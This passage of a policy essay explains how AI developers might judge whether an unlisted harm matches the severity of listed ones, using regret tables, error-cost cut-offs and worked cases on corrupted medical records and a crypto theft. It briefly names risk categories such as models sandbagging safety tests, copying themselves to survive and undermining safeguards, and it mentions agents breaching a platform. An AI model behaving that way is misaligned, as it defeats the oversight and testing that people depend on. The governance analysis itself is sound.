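3. They calculate each choice's regret in each future, meaning how much worse it does than the best choice for that future.
4. They look for the conditions in which a promising choice fails, then use them to design a better one.

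This simplified example has three futures for the hospital case. The figures are costs in millions of dollars and assume that full precautions work.

| Choice | Toll below the reference level | Toll above it, with early warning | Toll above it, with no warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the harm off the list | 0 | 210 | 210 | 200 |
| Monitor and prepare | 2 | 30 | 212 | 202 |
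| List it and take full precautions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Listing has by far the smallest maximum regret. The table also shows that monitoring works fairly well unless the attack comes without warning. The developer can therefore learn more by studying whether hospitals would detect an attack in time than by refining its estimate of the median death toll.

The method still requires judgment. Someone chooses which futures to include, and a developer could make listing look bad by adding one in which the precautions cost $500 million. Once analysts have found the conditions in which a choice fails, people must decide whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about.

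### Precautionary rules

Precautionary rules allow or require action before the evidence is complete. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might cause serious harm, or require whoever wants to carry out the activity to prove that it is safe.

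Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because precautions can also cause serious losses. If any possible serious harm were enough for a ban, a regulator could not approve a new drug that might kill patients, but also could not ban it and leave their disease untreated. Nordhaus uses an asteroid example to show a related problem, which is that an unlimited loss would justify any expense to prevent it.

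The charge is convincing against a rule with no minimum standard of evidence. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule, based on conditions that John Rawls had proposed. It tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they might gain beyond that outcome, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner also required the outcomes to be realistic. These conditions exclude far-fetched disasters, but people may disagree about whether a case meets them. Patients who need a new drug, for instance, care a great deal about the possible gain.

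Sunstein's objection is weaker against listing a harm than against banning a model, because a developer that lists the hospital attack must assess its risk and perhaps prepare safeguards, but may still release the model. However, if a developer listed every harm anyone could imagine, its staff would have less time for the most severe ones.

### Weighing the two errors

An assessor can compare these costs directly. Let p be the probability that the harm reaches the reference level if the event happens. C_over is the cost of wrongly including a harm that falls short, and C_miss is the cost of wrongly omitting one that qualifies. The expected cost of including the harm is (1 − p) × C_over, and the expected cost of omitting it is p × C_miss. Including it is better when:

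**p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_miss)**

In the hospital example, wrongly including the harm costs $10 million and wrongly omitting it costs $200 million, so the cut-off is 10 ÷ 210, or about 5%.

| Cost of omission compared with cost of inclusion | Cut-off for p |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 1% |

The assessor often doesn't need to know exactly how much worse one error is than the other. With p at 44%, listing the hospital attack is right if wrongly omitting it is more than about 1.3 times as bad as wrongly including it, and almost anyone who takes the attack seriously would accept that it is.

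Choosing the ratio still requires some independence from the developer, which pays most of the cost of unnecessary precautions, while patients suffer most of the harm from an omission. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set risk tolerances through a democratic process, as the US aviation regulator does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. They want AI developers to state their own tolerances openly until regulators set them. The same should apply to error costs. A regulator could set one ratio for all candidate harms, which would prevent a developer from lowering C_miss for a particular harm because it thinks that harm is unlikely.

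The definition of the event can also change the verdict. The 44% applies to attacks that succeed in corrupting the records. If the assessor counts every attempt as an event, and nine in ten attempts harm nobody, the chance of more than 50 deaths falls to 4.4%. That is just below the exact cut-off of 4.8%, so the harm would be removed from the list even though a successful attack would be just as deadly. The assessor should define the event by what must go wrong, and use an equally narrow definition for the listed harm.

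A low cut-off will produce many false alarms. Of the listed harms with about a 5% chance of reaching the reference level, about 19 in 20 would fall short of it. As the list grows, each addition takes attention from the others, so C_over rises and the cut-off should rise too.

Sometimes the assessor can give only a range for p. Wisakanto and colleagues compare their coarse severity bands to probability bounds analysis, a method that works with such ranges. If p is between 10% and 60%, the whole range is above 5%, so the assessor can list the harm. If p is between 2% and 20%, the range extends to both sides of 5%, so the rule doesn't determine whether to list the harm.

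### Provisional listing and a review date

A developer can then list the harm provisionally, which means monitoring it, preparing safeguards and setting a date for a final decision. In the hospital example, this corresponds to "monitor and prepare". Its value depends mainly on the chance of an early warning if the harm is severe:

| Chance of early warning | Values of p for which monitoring has the lowest expected cost |
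|---|---|
| 90% | About 1% to 17% |
| 50% | About 2% to 7% |
| None | Never |

At 44%, the hospital attack is well above both ranges, so full listing is better. Provisional listing suits a harm that is probably below the reference level, provided people would get some warning if it weren't. It is a poor compromise for a harm that could kill thousands of people before anyone noticed.

OpenAI's Research Categories are a real example of this approach. OpenAI uses them for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria for full tracking. Some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others are dangerous mainly because they could undermine existing safeguards. Besides nuclear and radiological capability, there are four categories:

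- acting on long tasks without human direction;
- underperforming on safety tests, known as sandbagging;
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources;
- undermining safeguards.

For each category, OpenAI commits to studying how harm could occur, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. It also describes possible responses, such as assuming a cautious upper estimate of what a model could do if it may be sandbagging, or moving the copying and survival category to full tracking. An internal safety group reviews the findings and decides whether they justify recommending changes.

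Putting an uncertain capability in one of these categories is better than leaving it off the list, because OpenAI has committed to specific work on them. But OpenAI promises only to review the categories "periodically". Without a set date, a category could stay under research for years while the models improve. OpenAI could add deadlines in the revision of the framework that it announced in August 2026.

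International trade law already includes a similar duty. A World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a country restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

The review date for an AI harm should depend on how fast the relevant capability is changing, and a new model or a serious incident should bring it forward. The developer should also decide in advance what happens if nobody completes the review. Moving the harm to the full list by default gives the developer a reason to finish the review, whereas removing it would reward delay.

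## Reaching and recording the decision, with a worked case

A developer can decide whether an unlisted harm is as severe as the listed ones in nine steps:

1. Check that the rule has an open clause and doesn't already list the harm.
2. Write down the reference level and the reason for choosing it.
3. Describe the unlisted harm in a consequence profile, with the same boundaries as for the listed harm.
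4. Convert deaths, injuries and costs into one unit, and keep separate lines for losses that have no accepted measure.
5. Remove any double counting, and note what nobody can restore.
6. Compare the total with the reference level. If it falls short, ask a panel whether the separate lines make up the difference.
7. Change each main input and see whether the verdict changes.
8. If the verdict is still in doubt, weigh the cost of wrongly including the harm against the cost of wrongly omitting it.
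9. Have someone outside the product team confirm the decision, record the reasons and set a review date.

The second step has to come before the third. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management as a process in which an organisation sets its criteria during planning, before it identifies or analyses any risk. An assessor who already knows that a harm comes to 60 deaths can argue plausibly for a reference level of 50 or 100, and so choose whether the harm exceeds it.

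### Corrupted medical records

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to merge and tidy its patients' records. A fault makes the agent change doses and delete allergy entries in the files of 2 million patients, and nobody notices for months. Over a year, the errors kill 200 patients, seriously injure 2,000 and cost $3 billion. Engineers restore most of the files from backups, but no correct copy survives for 100,000 patients.

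The state AI laws probably wouldn't cover an honest fault like this, since it fits none of the causes they list. In this example, the developer therefore works under an open clause like part (D) of SB 1047 and sets the reference level at 51 deaths. This is a demanding reading of the state laws' threshold, because 51 serious injuries would also exceed it.

The $3 billion has four parts:

- $1.3 billion to check and rebuild the records;
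- $0.8 billion to treat the injured patients;
- $0.6 billion in compensation to patients and families;
- $0.3 billion in earnings that the injured patients lost.

Compensation and lost earnings overlap with the casualties, because compensation is paid for the same deaths and injuries, and lost earnings are part of what an injury costs the patient. Removing both leaves $2.1 billion. Treatment costs stay in because hospitals and insurers pay most of them. The assessor then uses the EU railway weight for injuries and the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life.

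| Part of the harm | Calculation | Fatality equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 200 |
| Serious injuries | 2,000 ÷ 10 | 200 |
| Remaining costs | $2.1 billion ÷ $14.2 million | 148 |
| Total | | 548 |

The human toll alone is 400, nearly eight times the reference level, so the verdict doesn't depend on putting a price on a death. The 100,000 lost records go on a separate line and add no points. But if doctors keep making mistakes in later years because those patients' histories are missing, the assessor should extend the time horizon and count the additional casualties.

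The same harm falls well short of a reference level of 2,000 deaths. Lost trust in hospitals could make up the difference only if about 1,400 patients' loss of trust were as bad as one death, which few people would accept. However, the result depends on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to the "death or grave injury" of thousands of people. This case has 2,200 people dead or seriously injured, so it may meet that definition by headcount alone if every serious injury is considered grave.

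The next table shows the total in fatality equivalents when one input is ten times lower or higher.

| Input | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths (200) | 368 | 2,348 |
| Serious injuries (2,000) | 368 | 2,348 |
| Serious injuries per death (10) | 2,348 | 368 |
| Remaining costs ($2.1 billion) | 415 | 1,879 |
| Value of a statistical life ($14.2 million) | 1,879 | 415 |

None of these changes brings the total below 51. Even if the figures for deaths, injuries and costs are all ten times too high, the total is about 55. Against a level of 2,000, any one of three changes reverses the verdict: ten times as many deaths, ten times as many injuries, or counting each serious injury as a death, as the state laws do. Costs ten times as high would bring the total to 1,879, just short of the level. With the double counting left in, the total would have been 2,513, and that accounting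 mistake would have reversed the verdict.

How the developer defines the event could still reverse the lower verdict. If 40 hospitals used the agent and the developer treated each as a separate incident, the average would be about 14 fatality equivalents per incident. But a single fault caused all the harm and a single safeguard could have prevented it, which supports treating it as one incident.

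Uncertainty also affects the higher level more. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the true total is within a factor of ten of 548, and models this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution. The total then has about a 96% chance of exceeding the lower level of 51, and about an 18% chance of exceeding the higher level of 2,000. Under the error-cost rule, a developer using the higher level should still list the harm if wrongly omitting it would be more than about 4.6 times as bad as wrongly including it.

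### The Binance theft

The opposite problem is a huge financial loss with no reported deaths, as when hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. The National's *Binance covers 90 per cent of assets stolen in $6.3 billion hack* (2026) reports that some have called it the biggest crypto theft on record.

Binance put the total impact at about $6.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026) points out that this is not a final loss, because it includes roughly $3 billion that Binance described as frozen on blockchain networks. If all the frozen money is recovered, the remaining impact would be about $3.3 billion.

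Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the company was absorbing all of the losses (Altus, 2026, *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist*). By November 3, it had replenished 98% of the assets. This protected customers but moved the loss to Binance rather than undoing it. After withdrawals resumed, a net $3.6 billion left the exchange (Claims Journal, 2026, *Binance Details $3.6 Billion in Net Outflows After Cyber Theft*). An assessor would be wrong to add this to the $6.3 billion, because customers still own the money they move elsewhere.

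Both $3.3 billion and $6.3 billion are well above the $1 billion in the state laws. If that is the reference level, the theft is comparably severe. If the reference level is 51 deaths, the answer depends on the dollar value assigned to each death. At $14.2 million per death, $3.3 billion is equivalent to 232 deaths. It would be equivalent to fewer than 51 only if each death were valued at more than about $65 million.

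A good reason to hesitate before accepting that equivalence is that the loss fell on a large company that could pay it and stay open, and a dollar probably matters less to such a company than to a family. It seems reasonable to judge the theft as severe as the smallest financial loss in the state laws, and to leave open whether it is as bad as 51 deaths. The FBI blames North Korea, so the profile also needs a line for what the stolen money might pay for. If there is good evidence that it buys weapons, the harm could be much greater.

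Whether an AI law would cover the theft is a separate question from how severe it was. California's law also requires a listed cause, and the closest one here is what *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* calls autonomous crime. Futurism reported in November 2026 that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. People seem to have planned and directed the operation, so it probably wouldn't count as a crime that a model committed without meaningful human oversight.

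### Who should decide

A developer that interprets "comparable severity" narrowly has fewer harms to test for, fewer safeguards to pay for and fewer reasons to delay a release. The legal penalties do little to offset this incentive. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company that writes a narrow definition into its framework and follows it may not violate the law. ARI, an advocacy group, adds in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

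The companies' frameworks define severity poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, where 0% means a framework doesn't mention the subject. The median overall score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept.

| Company | How its framework describes the harm | Score for defining risk tolerance |
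|---|---|---|
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | 22% |
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion, from certain weapons or cyberattacks | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with no definition | Below 10% |

The medical records case, with 200 deaths, would exceed xAI's death threshold, but its cause is not on xAI's list. It would fall short of a threshold of thousands of deaths, and nobody outside Google DeepMind could tell what that company would decide. No company documented how it had set its tolerance, and almost none sought outside guidance or public input. Nine of the 12 scored 0% on committing to look for previously unknown risks, so most frameworks have no process for identifying an unlisted harm.

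Stelling and colleagues assessed only published commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. They work at SaferAI, whose staff helped write both the benchmark and G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, which came first with 34%. Still, anyone can check the central finding by looking for a definition of severity in the documents.

Internal committees are the obvious choice to make the decision, because their members can see unreleased models and confidential incident data. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Few other companies' frameworks describe this kind of oversight. At Anthropic, under the framework the evaluation covered, the chief executive and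 a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

Outside reviewers have less to lose from an inconvenient answer, but their instructions may be too narrow. Anthropic's framework provided for roughly yearly outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that remit could confirm that a severity assessment took place without asking whether 200 deaths should have counted.

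It is probably best to divide the work. Regulators should set the reference level and the exchange rates, since these are value judgments that affect the public. The developer can write the profile, because it knows the system best, and outside reviewers can check the facts and boundaries and look for double counting. A committee that doesn't answer to the product team can then decide, but the regulator should be able to overrule it.

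*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) contains recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. California has already passed laws on independent verification organisations and on a registry of AI auditors. The recommendations would create bodies that could check a comparison of severity, but they don't specify how to make one.

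The main argument for leaving more to companies is that they have most of the technical expertise. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) accept this as a reason to let companies design their own risk management, provided that government can verify what they report. They also warn that rules written too early may entrench ineffective policies. The argument from expertise is stronger for safeguards than for reference levels, because knowing how a model works doesn't help anyone decide how many injuries are as bad as a death.

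### Sorting incidents before the toll is known

Singer and colleagues count triage, the sorting of incident reports by urgency, among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

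A threshold based on confirmed harm can keep important incidents from being reported to the government. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, 2026). GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of the most serious cases. The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the detailed practices that three federal agencies published soon afterwards are voluntary (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

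When a developer must report an incident, it has little time to measure severity. SB 53 usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger to public health or safety, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026). In the medical records case, the developer would not know the death toll by then. Among 2 million people, about 18,000 die in an ordinary year, and that number typically varies by about 130 through chance alone. An extra 200 deaths would be hard to detect until doctors had reviewed individual files.

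The developer would know sooner how many files the agent had changed and for how long. EU rules on computer failures at financial firms use similar measures. Gomez and colleagues list the rules' thresholds, which include 100,000 affected clients and a duration of more than 24 hours. The medical records case, with 2 million patients and months of errors, is far above both. Such measures are a poor guide to severity, since a harmless spelling error in 2 million files would also exceed the thresholds, but they are good enough for deciding which incidents need a full assessment first.

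### The written record

The record should let a stranger repeat the assessment and reach the same verdict, or find the exact point of disagreement. For the medical records case, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Reference level | 51 deaths, with the reason and the date, which is earlier than the first estimate |
| Profile | One fault, one year, all affected patients; 200 deaths, 2,000 serious injuries, $3 billion |
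| Exchange rates | 10 serious injuries or $14.2 million per death, with sources |
| Double counting | $900 million removed, with the reason |
| Outside the total | 100,000 records that nobody can restore; lost trust in hospitals |
| Result | 548 fatality equivalents, and 368 to 2,348 when one input changes tenfold |
| Dissent | Two of nine reviewers reject pricing deaths in money, but accept the verdict because of the human toll |
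| Decision | Comparably severe; names of those who decided and their ties to the developer |
| Review date | In six months, or sooner if the agent gains new access; the harm stays listed if nobody completes the review |
| Past decisions | Earlier harms near the reference level, and reasons for any difference in treatment |

A developer also needs to record a decision that a harm does not qualify. Under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, an incident report must explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. A company that decides an incident does not qualify files no report, so outsiders may never see its reasoning. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they had excluded some types of risk. Cohere said it excluded nuclear and radiological risks because research on their likelihood and on how they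 would lead to harm is immature, but this reason does not address how severe the harm would be.

The developer should also preserve the evidence behind the profile. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that state laws require reports but do not specify what evidence a developer must keep. Here, the developer should save the agent's activity logs and copies of the altered files before engineers repair them. Otherwise, nobody could later check whether the agent's changes caused the 200 deaths.

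Past decisions help expose inconsistent exchange rates. At $14.2 million per death, the Binance theft is equivalent to between 232 and 444 deaths, so a developer that uses this rate for the medical records should also rank a similar theft as more severe than 51 deaths. A developer that rejects this ranking can give money less weight, but it then has to use the lower weight for the medical records too. The verdict on the medical records would stay the same, because the human toll is enough to support it.

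Public precedents will be scarce at first. California's Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the first report due January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law calls for anonymised and aggregated information, which may show how many incidents qualified but not why.

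The record should also preserve old versions of the reference level. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced the names of three oversight councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. Without a dated list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

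### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the record |
|---|---|
| Someone chose the reference level after seeing the result | The level has a later date than the first estimate, or is just above it |
| The assessor compared the harm with the worst listed example | The record describes a pandemic but not the least severe outcome that counts |
| Likelihood affected the severity estimate | The word "unlikely" appears in the profile |
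| The developer split one harm into many | Several rejected incidents have the same cause |
| The developer waited for proof of harm | The profile gives zero deaths although nobody has looked for any |
| The assessor treated an unmeasured loss as zero | Lost trust or privacy appears nowhere |
| The result looks more precise than it is | The record gives a total of 548 without a range |
| The process rejects everything | No unlisted harm has ever qualified |

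These signs are reasons for a reviewer to ask for the earlier drafts, but none of them proves that a verdict is wrong. A developer may have rejected ten harms because all ten were minor, or changed a reference level because the law changed.

Two precautions make the first and last failures less likely. One group can set the reference level while another writes the profile, with neither seeing the other's work until both have finished. Reviewers can also add an unannounced test case with a known answer, such as a disguised account of a past disaster that killed several hundred people. If the process rejects that case at a reference level of 51 deaths, the developer should reopen its earlier rejections.
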